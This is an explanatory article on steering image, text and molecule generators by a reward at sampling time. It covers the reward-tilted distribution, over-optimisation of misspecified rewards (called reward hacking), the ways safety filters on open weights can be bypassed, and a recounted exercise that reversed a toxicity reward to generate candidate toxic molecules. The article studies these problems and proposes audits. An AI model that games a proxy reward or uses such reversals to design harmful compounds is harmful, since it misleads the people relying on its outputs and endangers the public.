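# Steering generative models by a reward at sampling time, and the risk of a misspecified reward

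## What it means to steer a generative model by a reward

A generative model is a program that produces new objects, such as images, passages of text or molecules, that resemble its training examples. Steering by a reward changes what the model produces without changing the model itself. A separate function, the reward, scores each output with a single number, and an algorithm adjusts the sampling so that high-scoring outputs come up more often. Researchers use this to get images that people find more pleasing, text that raters prefer, or candidate drugs that should bind more tightly to a protein. They also call the technique inference-time alignment or reward guidance. Its main risk is that the reward is only a proxy for what people want. Where the two differ, steering favours the wrong outputs, and stronger steering favours them more.

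### Generation as sampling

Many different pictures of a dog are acceptable, and some are more typical than others. *An Introduction to Flow Matching and Diffusion Models* (Holderrieth and Erives, 2026) represents this variety as a probability distribution over images. Generating a picture then means drawing one at random from that distribution. Let p(x) be the probability that a pretrained model, called the base model, produces the output x.

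Image generators produce a sample in small steps. An image is stored as a list of numbers, 786,432 of them for 512 by 512 pixels with three colour channels, though many systems work on a compressed version. During training, a neural network receives real images blended with random noise and learns which direction to move the numbers to get from noise towards an image. To generate, the program fills the list with pure noise. It then repeatedly uses the network to compute a direction for the current list and moves the numbers a little way along it, until the noise has become an image. FLUX.1, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters, typically takes a few dozen steps. A flow model follows the computed directions exactly, so all its randomness lies in the starting noise, while a diffusion model adds a little fresh noise at each step. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes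 how the broad layout settles before the details in both cases. Because the image forms gradually, an algorithm can intervene before it is finished.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in a vocabulary of tens of thousands. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) compares choosing the next token to throwing a dart at a line divided into segments, one per token, with lengths proportional to the tokens' probabilities. The model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation with the longer text. Even the most likely long text is very improbable. If the most likely token has probability 0.45 at every step, the model will choose the most likely token at seven steps in a row only about once in 270 tries. The finished text is a sample from a distribution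 over an enormous number of possible texts, so we can use the same notation, p(x), for text and for images.

### What a reward can be

Some rewards are simple formulas, such as "blueness", which researchers use for testing and which is the average blue in a picture minus the average red and green. Others are reward models, which are neural networks trained to produce the score. For example, *Unified Control for Inference-Time Guidance of Denoising Diffusion Models* (2025) steers image generation with the LAION aesthetic predictor, which was trained on 176,000 human ratings of images on a scale from 1 to 10.

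Human-preference models learn from comparisons instead. A person sees two images for the same prompt and picks one. The usual way to turn these choices into scores, described in *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024), assumes that the probability of picking the first image is σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the images' scores and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) maps any number to between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the network so that these probabilities fit the recorded choices. An image that scores one point higher than the other then has a predicted 73 per cent chance of being picked, and one that scores three points higher has a 95 per cent chance. Three such models appear throughout research on image steering, and *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) lists their training data: 137,000 preference samples for ImageReward, more than 500,000 images with users' choices for PickScore,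 and 798,000 preferences for HPSv2.

In drug and protein design, the reward is often a predicted binding strength, ideally based on laboratory measurements. *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) explains that when there are no measurements, designers use the output of the structure predictor AlphaFold3 or of docking software, which estimates how well a molecule fits a protein. Among docking programs, Glide is more accurate, but AutoDock Vina is much faster. A steering algorithm may need thousands of scores, so speed often matters a lot, and choosing a faster but less accurate program introduces some of the error in the reward.

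### Steering compared with fine-tuning

*Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) describes steering as keeping the base model fixed and modifying only the sampling procedure. The simplest method, best-of-n, draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward. Other methods intervene at every step of generation. Fine-tuning, the other way to make a model's outputs score higher, continues the training with the reward as the goal. This changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

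People steer mainly because it is easy to set up. Anyone with a base model and a reward can start without a training run and can quickly switch to a different reward. Uehara and colleagues add that steering also works on an already fine-tuned model, and that it uses the reward directly, whereas fine-tuning first converts the reward into training data and may lose information in the process. However, steering requires extra computation for every output, while fine-tuning does most of its extra computation once.

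Because steering happens at sampling time, an error in the reward affects the next sample, with no training run in which someone might notice it first. But removing the reward restores the base model exactly, unless someone has trained a model on the steered outputs in the meantime.

### The reward-tilted distribution

Which distribution should a steered model sample from? Maximising the average reward and nothing else has an unhelpful answer: produce the single highest-scoring output every time. That throws away all variety, along with everything the base model has learned about what real images or sentences look like. So the usual formulation charges a price for moving away from the base model. It measures the move by the KL divergence,

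KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) · log( q(x) / p(x) ),

where q is the steered distribution and the sum runs over all outputs. The KL divergence is zero when q and p are the same and positive otherwise; with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The goal is then to choose q so as to maximise

E_q[r] − KL(q‖p) / λ,

where E_q[r] is the average reward under q and the positive number λ sets the steering strength. A large λ makes departures from the base model cheap.

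This problem has an exact solution, the reward-tilted distribution:

p_λ(x) = p(x) · exp(λ · r(x)) / Z, with Z = Σ p(x) · exp(λ · r(x)).

Each output keeps its base probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and Z rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The proof in Lu's lecture notes, *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026), takes three lines. For any candidate q, write out its divergence from p_λ:

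KL(q‖p_λ) = KL(q‖p) − λ · E_q[r] + log Z.

Divide by λ and rearrange:

E_q[r] − KL(q‖p) / λ = (log Z) / λ − KL(q‖p_λ) / λ.

The left side is the quantity to maximize. On the right, log Z does not depend on q, and the subtracted divergence is never negative and is zero only when q equals p_λ. So p_λ is the only distribution that maximizes it. Lu writes the strength as β instead of λ, while Uehara and colleagues divide the reward by a "temperature" α, which equals 1/λ.

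Several familiar techniques are tilts. If the reward is the logarithm of a classifier's probability that x shows a dog, then by Bayes' rule λ = 1 gives exactly the base model's distribution over dog pictures. Lowering a language model's temperature, which makes its text more predictable, tilts each token draw with the token's own log-probability as the reward. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the tilted distribution unchanged, because the extra factor cancels in Z, while doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling λ.

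The exponential form depends on measuring closeness by KL divergence. Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026) point out in *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* that no distance between distributions is canonical, and that other choices lead to other target distributions. KL is also the common choice for fine-tuning. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) notes that the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is the same tilted distribution. In theory, then, a misspecified reward causes the same problems for steering and fine-tuning.

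### A worked example

Suppose a base model can produce only three outputs. A has probability 0.70 and reward 0, B has probability 0.25 and reward 1, and C has probability 0.05 and reward 3. At λ = 1 the weights are 0.70 for A, 0.25 × e ≈ 0.68 for B and 0.05 × e³ ≈ 1.00 for C. Dividing by their sum, 2.38, gives probabilities of about 0.29, 0.29 and 0.42, so C goes from the rarest output to the most common. At λ = 2 the probabilities are about 0.03, 0.08 and 0.89.

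If C really is the best output, steering is doing what it should. But suppose C is defective, say a garish image that the reward model scores far too highly, and people would value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. The table shows the average reward and the average true value as the steering strength increases.

| λ | A | B | C | Average reward | Average true value | KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
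| 0 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 1.55 | 0.29 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 2.74 | 0.08 | 2.37 |

The average reward increases down the whole column. The true value rises slightly at first, because mild steering moves probability from A to B as well as to C. It peaks at λ ≈ 0.65 and then falls sharply, which someone tracking only the reward would miss.

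A high reward can outweigh a very low base probability. If we add a fourth output D with a base probability of one in a million and a reward of 10, it takes under 1 per cent of the draws at λ = 1 and about 96 per cent at λ = 2. Only an output with a base probability of exactly zero stays at zero under any finite reward, because zero times any finite number is zero. Exact zeros are rare in language models because, as Aboulalaâ notes, the standard formula gives every token in the vocabulary a strictly positive probability. They appear when the sampling procedure removes unlikely tokens before the draw, as many systems do.

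### Misspecified rewards and over-optimisation

The column of true values in the table represents the true objective, which is what the people responsible want from the output. In practice nobody has a formula for this objective, so they use a reward instead. A reward is misspecified if it ranks outputs differently from the true objective in some region that matters. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines misspecification in nearly the same way, as a failure to preserve the preference ordering of the true objective.

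If the reward puts every pair of outputs in the same order as the true value, exact steering never lowers the average true value, even if the reward's scores greatly exaggerate the gaps between outputs. As λ increases, the average true value under the tilted distribution changes at a rate equal to the covariance between reward and true value under that distribution. This covariance cannot be negative when the two functions agree on the order. The average can fall only if the reward misorders at least one pair and steering puts enough probability on that pair. In the example, the misordered pair is B and C. This error barely affects the average true value at λ = 0.5 but largely determines it at λ = 2. The "region that matters" therefore depends on how hard one steers, and a reward can rank the base model's ordinary outputs well and still fail on D.

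Over-optimisation is steering so hard that the reward keeps rising while the true objective falls. Many authors call it reward hacking, and *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the point where the decline begins the hacking threshold. Skalse and colleagues define hackability, a related property of the reward itself. As restated in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), a reward is hackable if it scores one way of behaving strictly above another that is strictly better by the true objective. The rows for λ = 0.5 and λ = 2 are such a pair. A hackable reward makes over-optimisation possible, but whether it happens depends on how far the steering goes.

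Real reward models make mistakes of this kind. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports steering two image models by HPSv2.1, a human-preference model, on the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". The experiment adjusted the starting noise of 5,000 images per model over 20 steps. Steering could make the faces more attractive instead of bringing them closer to the prompt. The fault is easy to see here because a more attractive face fits the prompt less well. With an ordinary portrait prompt, the same change would probably pass for an improvement.

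### Approximation error

So far the sampler has drawn exactly from the reward-tilted distribution. Practical samplers do not, and the gap between that distribution and the one a steering method actually samples from is the approximation error, which is separate from reward misspecification. If a sampler targeting λ = 1 in the example returns C in 80 draws out of 100 instead of 42, that is an approximation error even if C deserves its high score. A better sampler can reduce this error but can't correct the reward, since even an exact sampler using the faulty reward would produce the defect at the rate given by the formula.

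Steering is difficult because it has to act on unfinished outputs, while a reward applies to finished ones. Exact steering needs, at each step, the average of exp(λ · r) over all the finished images that the current partly generated image could still become. No general method computes this efficiently. *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards* (2026) notes that without further assumptions the task is intractable even for quadratic rewards, which are among the simplest nontrivial rewards. Most methods therefore use a few guesses at the finished image instead, often just one.

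Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, worked out the effect of that substitution in a case that can be solved exactly, with a bell-shaped base distribution and a reward that falls with the squared distance from a target point. Let s be λ times the variance of the base distribution. Exact tilting multiplies the variance by 1/(1 + 2s), while steering with a single guess multiplies it by exp(−2s). At s = 1 the exact method keeps 33 per cent of the original variance and the one-guess method keeps 14 per cent. At s = 2 they keep 20 per cent and 2 per cent. Roughly, each step of the one-guess method pushes without allowing for the pushes of later steps, so the outputs crowd together near the target. Dandapanthula and Boffi call this reward hacking too, which can be confusing because there is nothing wrong with the reward.

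They then used the blueness reward to steer FLUX.1 as it generated pictures of a fox in a sweater. The usual approximation produced overwhelmingly blue pictures in which the fox's orange fur washed out. After a correction that reduces the push at the steps where the approximation overshoots, the fox stayed orange while the sweater and the background turned blue. Both methods used the same reward and base model, so a good part of the damage must come from how the sampler applied the reward. It is harder to tell how much of the damage is approximation error in the strict sense, because nobody can compute the exact tilted distribution of FLUX.1 for comparison, and because the correction also, in effect, makes the steering gentler.

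## Deciding who answers for the reward

The two sets of fox pictures that Dandapanthula and Boffi produced came from the same base model and the same reward, yet only one set had washed-out fur. That is awkward for the most natural way of assigning responsibility for a steered model's output, which leaves the sampler out. It puts the whole burden on the person who specifies the reward, by an argument in three steps:

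1. The sampler works in the same way whatever reward it receives.
2. The base model is fixed, so it is the same whether the steered output turns out well or badly.
3. Therefore the difference between good and bad output lies in the reward, and whoever specified the reward answers for it.

Much of this is right, but every step needs a qualification, and the qualifications bring other people back in.

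### Any reward will do

In the formula for the reward-tilted distribution, r(x) can be any scoring function, and practical methods are nearly as general. *Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Noise Trajectory Search* (Ramesh and Mardani, 2025) describes a method that draws several candidates for the random noise at each step of generation, predicts the finished image each would produce, and keeps the candidate with the best score. The method needs only a number from the reward. Ramesh and Mardani applied it to Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, with three unrelated rewards: the picture's brightness, how small a file it compresses to, and how well it matches the prompt according to CLIP, a network that compares images with text. With the same settings throughout, the average brightness score rose from 0.48 to 0.71, compressibility from 0.63 to 0.81, and the CLIP score from 0.25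 to 0.30.

Some samplers accept only certain kinds of reward. The method in *Test-time Scaling of Diffusions with Flow Maps* (Sabour, Albergo and colleagues, 2025) needs a differentiable reward, meaning that a program can calculate how a small change in each pixel would change the score. It can't directly use the size of a compressed file, which isn't differentiable. But this restriction is technical and doesn't depend on whether the aim is good. The method could use a neural network that scores how misleading a picture is, but not scores from a committee of careful human judges. So the first step stands, at least for the sake of argument.

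### What a fixed base model still contributes

Steering at sampling time leaves the model's weights unchanged, so anyone can run the same prompt from the same starting noise with and without the reward and compare the results. But the fixed model still affects the output. It limits what steering can reach, and steering may leave the model's own faults in place.

Sabour and colleagues' experiments show how the base model can limit steering. They used a version of FLUX.1 that had been trained further to generate an image in four steps. On a benchmark of 600 prompts, with a separate model judging the images, the original FLUX.1 passed 30 per cent of the tests of written text in images, and the fast version passed under 4 per cent. Steering the fast version by selection alone, with 256 candidates in each of ten rounds, raised its pass rate to about 22 per cent, still below that of the unsteered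 original. Their own method, which also uses the reward to change the direction of each generation step, raised the fast version's pass rate to about 48 per cent. They explain that methods that only select stay within the base model's distribution, while methods that change the generation process can leave it. How much the base model limits the result therefore depends on the sampler.

The way faults pass through follows from the tilt itself. If two outputs x and y have the same reward, then

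p_λ(x) / p_λ(y) = p(x) / p(y)

at every steering strength, because both base probabilities receive the same factor. Suppose a base model draws nine male surgeons for every female one, and the reward measures only sharpness and gives men and women equal scores. Exact steering then gives nine to one as well. The person who specified the reward did not cause the imbalance, though they could have chosen a reward that corrected it. Whether that makes them responsible for it is a moral question that the argument skips, since it considers only what the reward changes.

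### The same reward through two samplers

The third step assumes that once the base model is fixed, only the reward can make the difference. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Lookahead Sample Reward Guidance for Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models*. They steered one base model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, by one reward, ImageReward, using several samplers. They also recorded HPS, a different human-preference score, and GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether the objects in an image match the prompt. Neither was part of the reward.

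| Sampler | ImageReward (steered) | HPS | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | −0.001 | 0.263 | 0.426 |
| Universal Guidance | 0.326 | 0.236 | 0.355 |
| LiDAR (Kim and colleagues' method) | 0.384 | 0.276 | 0.478 |

Both steering methods raised the reward by a similar amount, but one made the pictures worse on the other measures while the other improved them. The comparison calls for some caution because Kim and colleagues designed one of the competing methods, and each method ran at its own strength setting. Still, these rows suggest that the reward alone doesn't determine whether the output is good.

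The reward also seems partly responsible. Kim and colleagues found that ImageReward agrees fairly well with the other scores on images that the base model produces. They attribute the damage under Universal Guidance to samples moving away from realistic images, where a high score no longer means much. On that account, the bad result required both a reward that is unreliable on unrealistic images and a sampler that produces them.

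### What the authors of steering methods say

Many machine-learning papers now include a short statement on the possible harms of the work, and several papers on steering methods use it to warn about the reward. Kim and colleagues warn against combining their method with "harmful or poorly designed reward functions" and suggest invisible watermarks as one protection. Sabour and colleagues write that reward-guided methods may inherit biases from reward models. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment*, which offers a way to score unfinished images with less computation, acknowledges that its own method could make it easier to optimise towards all kinds of rewards, including harmful ones, though it adds that this risk is not unique to the method.

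Reward developers can in turn point to the generative model. *Joint Reward Modeling* (2026), which presents a reward model for image editing, states that the risks of misleading edits and identity manipulation come from image generation and editing technology and are not "introduced by the reward model alone". Each of these statements is reasonable on its own, but if everyone takes responsibility only for their own component, nobody is responsible for the combined system.

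Conference rules leave open who answers for the reward. *Towards More General Control of Diffusion Models Using Jeffrey Guidance* (2026) reproduces a conference checklist on which authors should point out any direct path from their work to harm. They need not mention that "a generic algorithm for optimizing neural networks" could help people train deepfake generators faster. A steering method is also generic, since it accepts any reward, but its path to harm is shorter because it works on a finished generator without a further training run. The paper includes an impact statement even though its method is generic.

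### Whether the filters remain in place

Ramesh and Mardani write that their methods are simply algorithms for sampling from models that others have already released, "hence safeguards paired with those models remain in place". Their example is the checker that accompanies Stable Diffusion models and removes images with sexual or otherwise harmful content. If they are right, the developer of the base model keeps a share of the responsibility and the means to act on it.

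The claim holds best for a hosted service, where the provider runs the model on its own computers and customers receive only what passes the filter. Most customers can steer only by requesting several images and keeping the one they like best, so they apply their reward only to images that have already passed. If the provider offers deeper steering, it can still check the finished image.

With downloadable weights the claim is much weaker. The checker is a separate program that runs after the image model, and the person running the model decides whether to use it. Steering at every step requires control over the sampling process, so most of it is also done on models with downloadable weights. Ramesh and Mardani ran their experiments on a single graphics processor. Biologists face the same difficulty. According to *Responsible AI in biotechnology*, people with open enough access, for instance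 to the weights, can strip out even the extensive safeguards of large language models. Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, add that releasing weights is irrevocable, and that nobody can add safeguards afterwards or monitor how people use the model.

Some developers instead train the model to avoid certain outputs. This safeguard is in the weights, so it is included when someone downloads the model. But the training makes those outputs rare, not impossible, and a high enough reward can make them common, as it did for the one-in-a-million output D in the worked example. A filter on finished outputs doesn't have this weakness, because it checks each one no matter how improbable it was.

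Even a filter that stays in place covers only the harms its makers had in mind. The dangers Ramesh and Mardani list for their method include deepfakes tailored to escape detection and images that reinforce stereotypes. A filter for sexual content would let through a realistic image of a politician at a meeting that never took place.

### The person who puts the parts together

The argument supports a narrower claim than its conclusion. A reward introduces a ranking that was not there before, and somebody chose it, often not the person who built it. A developer may use ImageReward for a purpose its makers never considered. The makers can reasonably be held responsible for describing which people and images their data came from. But only the developer knows the purpose and can compare the steered pictures with the unsteered ones, change the strength, swap the sampler or switch on the filter.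 So the best candidate is whoever connects a reward to a base model for some purpose, and they are responsible for the connection as well as the reward.

Responsibility is harder to assign when a hosted service accepts its customers' rewards. Sabour and colleagues turn a yes-or-no question into a reward by giving the image and the question to a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about pictures, and scoring how strongly it favours "yes" over "no". With this method, anyone who can type a question can specify a reward. If responsibility always fell on whoever specified the reward, it would fall on the customer, who may not know that a question can make a poor reward. The provider built the feature and has seen thousands of such questions, so it is in a better position to know.

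### Ways in which a reward can be wrong

Sabour and colleagues wanted "an analog clock showing exactly 4:45" and used the reward question "Is the analog clock showing 4:45?". The search produced a clock with its hands at the wrong time and the text "4:45" written on its face, and the vision-language model gave it a high score. This reward is a **poor proxy** because it measures something that usually accompanies the goal, and steering finds a case where the reward is high but the goal isn't met.

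Molecular design relies almost entirely on proxy rewards. *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* lists some of them, including docking scores for binding and other formulas for drug-likeness or ease of manufacture. *Iterative Distillation for Reward-Guided Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models in Biomolecular Design* (2025) warns that such rewards may be only loosely related to real usefulness. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules* describes the typical result of using docking scores as the reward. The generator adds long, flexible, greasy chains that touch the protein in many places, which raises the score but makes the molecule a worse drug and harder to produce. That paper describes reinforcement learning, but steering by the same score would face the same flaw.

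*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* gives a case where a more accurate predictor would not solve the problem. Some cancer drugs, called molecular glues, work by sticking a harmful protein to part of the cell's disposal machinery. Stronger sticking does not always mean more disposal, because the process has several later steps. Past some point, rewarding stronger sticking would therefore reduce disposal, and predicting it perfectly would only make designers more likely to choose the wrong molecule.

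A reward may also have a **missing term**. In Ramesh and Mardani's experiments, the brightness and compressibility rewards depended only on the image, not on the prompt. Ramesh and Mardani tested prompts that conflict with the reward, such as a black lizard with the brightness reward. The search often raised the score by shrinking or hiding the subject, and at high settings it sometimes produced completely white images, or single-colour ones for compressibility. They remark that one could construe this as "extreme efficacy" of the method, which is true if the reward is the only measure. In a separate experiment with small images, the average brightness reached 0.98 on a scale where pure white scores 1, so nearly all the images must have been close to white. The sampler also contributed to these failures, since they came from noise far outside the range on which the base model was trained.

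A reward with a **reversed sign** measures the right property but steers the model in the wrong direction. The best-known case is an exercise that Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and colleagues published in 2022, recounted in Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. Their small drug-discovery company, which normally penalized predicted toxicity in candidate drugs, was invited to speak at a conference on chemical and biological weapons. For the talk, the researchers rewarded toxicity instead. In under six hours the software produced about 40,000 candidate molecules, many of which it predicted to be highly toxic. Urbina said that the process was no different from their ordinary work. The researchers stopped without narrowing down the list, and nobody made or tested any of the molecules.

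Experts disagree about how much this proves about weapons. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told the magazine that past weapons programmes had repeatedly shown a gap between what seems possible in theory and what works in practice. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thought the speed of the process could still help someone with bad intentions. The lesson about rewards is clearer, because replacing r by −r in the tilted distribution exactly reverses the ranking. A model that recognises danger more accurately therefore steers more effectively towards it when its reward is reversed. Here the researchers reversed the sign on purpose, but a sign error in the code would have the same effect.

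A reward can also reflect the **taste of too few people**. Ramesh and Mardani mention that a reward could encode cultural or demographic biases, but they give no example. Suppose a base model produces two styles of portrait equally often, and its users are evenly divided between them. The people who rated images for the reward model all came from one country, and 70 per cent of them picked the first style. Under the usual formula for turning choices into scores, that style gets a lead of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points. It then makes up 70 per cent of the output at λ = 1 and about 93 per cent at λ = 3. The raters made no mistakes, but the reward reflects their preferences rather than the users', and steering at λ = 3 exaggerates those preferences.

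Finally, an aim can be **harmful by intention**, as with a reward for pictures that deceive people. This doesn't fit the definition of a misspecified reward, because the reward may match what its author wants perfectly. Comparing the two will then reveal no problem. Only someone with a different objective can object, so the reward's author can't be the only person who answers for it.

### Safeguards proposed for design tools

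Urbina and colleagues suggested putting users on a waiting list while someone checks their credentials, and offering the software only through an online interface that could limit how many molecules each user generates. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought such rules could be premature. Since then, proposals have grown in number faster than safeguards. Hanke and colleagues cite a survey of more than 1,100 biological AI models in which fewer than 1.5 per cent had any protection against misuse, and note that no legally binding requirements exist.

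Some proposals focus on outputs. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* recommends checking answers against databases of controlled substances, keeping logs for later investigation, and sending riskier projects to review boards. *HybridMolGen*, which presents a molecule generator, promises mandatory toxicity filters but also promises to release the trained model. Releasing the model undercuts the filters unless they are very hard to remove, for the same reasons that apply to image filters.

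*Know your scientist* argues that checking outputs works poorly for biology. Screening software misses new designs because it looks for similarity to known pathogens, and nobody can yet predict reliably whether an unfamiliar design is dangerous. The paper therefore proposes verifying users as well. *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), from a working group of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), recommends continued monitoring of AI tools and identifies sharing information with member states about signs of possible misuse as an important preventive measure. It adds that misuse can also come from ignorance or from trusting automated results too much.

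Hanke and colleagues propose starting review earlier, before a model is trained. It would be triggered if developers can reasonably expect a dangerous capability or plan to train on sensitive data about pathogens. Reviewers would weigh risks against benefits and recommend proportionate precautions. Universities, companies and funders would run the process, which would be voluntary at first. The proposal covers models that generate designs as well as models that predict biological properties, which people use as rewards when steering.

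## Testing a reward before anything is optimised against it

A team can test a reward before using it to steer a base model, because scoring outputs requires no steering. The team can collect a fixed set of outputs, called an audit set, run the reward on them and look for scores that go against what it wants. The work has five steps: writing down the true objective, finding out whose judgements trained the reward and on what material, scoring pairs of outputs that differ in one attribute, searching for the outputs with the highest and lowest scores, and running several rewards on the same material.

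### State the true objective

Without a written objective, nobody can say whether a surprising score is an error. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, had a model rewrite 300 ordinary image captions as requests for deliberately unattractive pictures, such as ones with bad lighting or clashing colours. They then had HPSv3, a human-preference model, score two pictures against each request, one that followed the request and one made from the original caption. In one example, the picture made from the original caption scored 11.56 and the one that followed the request scored 0.17. HPSv3 also gives Munch's *The Scream* 5.23, while typical polished AI images get between 10 and 15.

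Guo and colleagues don't regard this as a technical failure, because the developers of such models aim for general taste. The scores might be fine for a stock-photo site, but they would make HPSv3 a misspecified reward for an illustrator's tool. So the written objective should specify who the outputs are for, which differences should change the score, and which aim takes priority when two conflict.

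### Find out whose judgements trained it

The instructions that raters received are a good place to start. According to *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, PickScore's raters had to click the image they personally preferred. Raters for the HPS models had to weigh personal aesthetic appeal along with image quality and fit to the prompt. ImageReward's raters judged fit to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness.

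To see how much the wording of the instruction matters, the researchers asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces, telling them that all were AI-generated when half were real photographs. Among the real photographs, people tended to rank the faces they found more attractive higher. Asking them to judge image quality rather than aesthetic preference weakened this tendency (p = 0.028 for the difference) but didn't remove it.

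Whose judgements the developers discarded also matters. Guo and colleagues note that almost 89 per cent of HPSv3's raters were between 18 and 40, and that each had to reach 80 per cent agreement with professional artists before taking part. Training used only the image pairs on which raters agreed with more than 95 per cent confidence. Unusual tastes would show up mainly in the disagreements, which this procedure discards.

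Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced the origins of one reward and then checked its scores. They studied the LAION aesthetic predictor, which also selected training images for early versions of Stable Diffusion. They reconstructed its history from a blog post, code repositories and an unlisted video. Christoph Schuhmann, the founder of the non-profit LAION, built it alone. He chose the network by looking at its results and the mix of data by what he called his "subjective taste". The data came from three collections of ratings from 1 to 10:

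| Collection | Images | Who rated them | Median ratings per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 | Members of an English-language photography contest site, 2002–2012 | 201 |
| SAC | 146,372 | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1 |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 | 18 AI enthusiasts | 1 |

Fifty volunteers gave 87 per cent of the SAC ratings. On the contest site, members rated each photograph against the theme of its contest, and entries on themes such as fear tended to score lower. The predictor was trained without the themes, as if every rating were an absolute measure of quality.

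Taylor and colleagues then looked at which images score at least 6.5, a common threshold for "high quality". In a web collection of about 1.2 billion images that the predictor had already rated 4.5 or higher, about 625,000 meet it. Captions in that top group mention women more often than expected by chance, and mention men, LGBTQ+ people, Jews and Muslims less often. The word "woman" or "women" appears in 15,706 of them, "gay" or "gays" in 102, and "non-binary" in none. These counts cover only captions, so they miss anyone the caption doesn't describe.

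Only 177 of 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art scored 6.5 or higher, including 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. None came from the museum's African, Oceanian, Egyptian, Islamic or Greek and Roman collections. Part of that gap may reflect medium rather than culture, because the predictor also tends to score flat pictures above photographs of objects. The third collection, WikiArt, mostly avoids this problem because it consists largely of western visual art. In WikiArt, 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, a painter of French city scenes, scored 6.5 or higher, compared with one of 762 by Picasso. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6.

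Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor is closer to a measure of photorealism than of beauty. A plausible cause is that about 60 per cent of its training images were contest photographs, but the researchers didn't test this by retraining the predictor on other ratings.

### Score matched pairs

A matched pair is two outputs that are alike except in one attribute, so any difference in score must come from that attribute. *Attractive Faces* used an editing network to strengthen or weaken each of 40 attributes in 100 photographs of faces, which gave 16,000 images. For four of the five human-preference models tested, attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score of any attribute, from 0.49 to 0.68. For the fifth, ImageReward, it came fourth, at 0.30, which fits the instructions its raters received. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026)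 applies the same idea to sets of images that differ only in race or gender.

However, the edit itself can make the test misleading. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, lightened and darkened the skin in pictures of faces and left the rest of each picture unchanged. On 54 computer-generated faces, the LAION predictor gave darker skin higher scores. Picking the best of four versions shifted the chosen skin tone by 26 degrees on a dermatological scale, roughly one step on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale of skin types. On 210 real photographs, the shift was 0.2 degrees, indistinguishable from zero, and both lightening and darkening the skin tended to lower the score.

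Xu then changed the lightness of everything except the skin, and the penalty was about the same. So on real photographs, the predictor was mostly penalising the edit. Xu proposes that a pair is valid only if the edit changes nothing else in the composition, leaves no visible damage, and is confirmed by measurement to have changed the attribute. Editing skin lightness meets all three conditions, but editing body width meets none, because widening a body distorts the picture.

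This problem affects the attractiveness result less. A penalty for editing would lower the score whether an edit strengthened or weakened the attribute, so it is unlikely to produce a correlation with the direction of the edit. But an edit towards "attractive" may also make a face younger or smoother, and the score might be responding to those changes.

For text, earlier audits list attributes to test. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that five strong language reward models still have biases related to length, overconfidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a method for finding attributes that nobody has listed, which generates possible explanations for a reward's scores and tests them with counterfactual edits. From 50 pairs of answers, it found six suspected biases, including needless elaboration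 and prestigious-sounding language.

### Averages that hide opposite biases

Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, turned existing test collections on safety, morality, ethics and social bias into pairs of texts, ran 27 models on them, and examined five strong reward models closely. One collection, StereoSet, has several continuations for each short context, including a stereotype and its opposite. The table shows how often Skywork-8B, one of the five, gave the anti-stereotypical continuation the higher score. The percentages are calculated from the log-odds in the paper.

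| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Anti-stereotype scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 976 | 57% |
| Profession | 827 | 42% |
| Gender | 242 | 36% |
| Religion | 78 | 60% |
| All | 2,123 | 49% |

The bottom row is the average of the others, weighted by the number of pairs. It looks almost perfectly neutral because the reward's bias against stereotypes about race and religion offsets its bias towards those about profession and gender. However, steering acts on one request at a time. If someone asks for a story about a nurse, the gender and profession rows apply, and the reward pushes towards the stereotype. Skywork-8B is not unusual in favouring gender stereotypes. Of the 16 dedicated reward models in the study, 12 did so significantly, and none significantly favoured the opposite.

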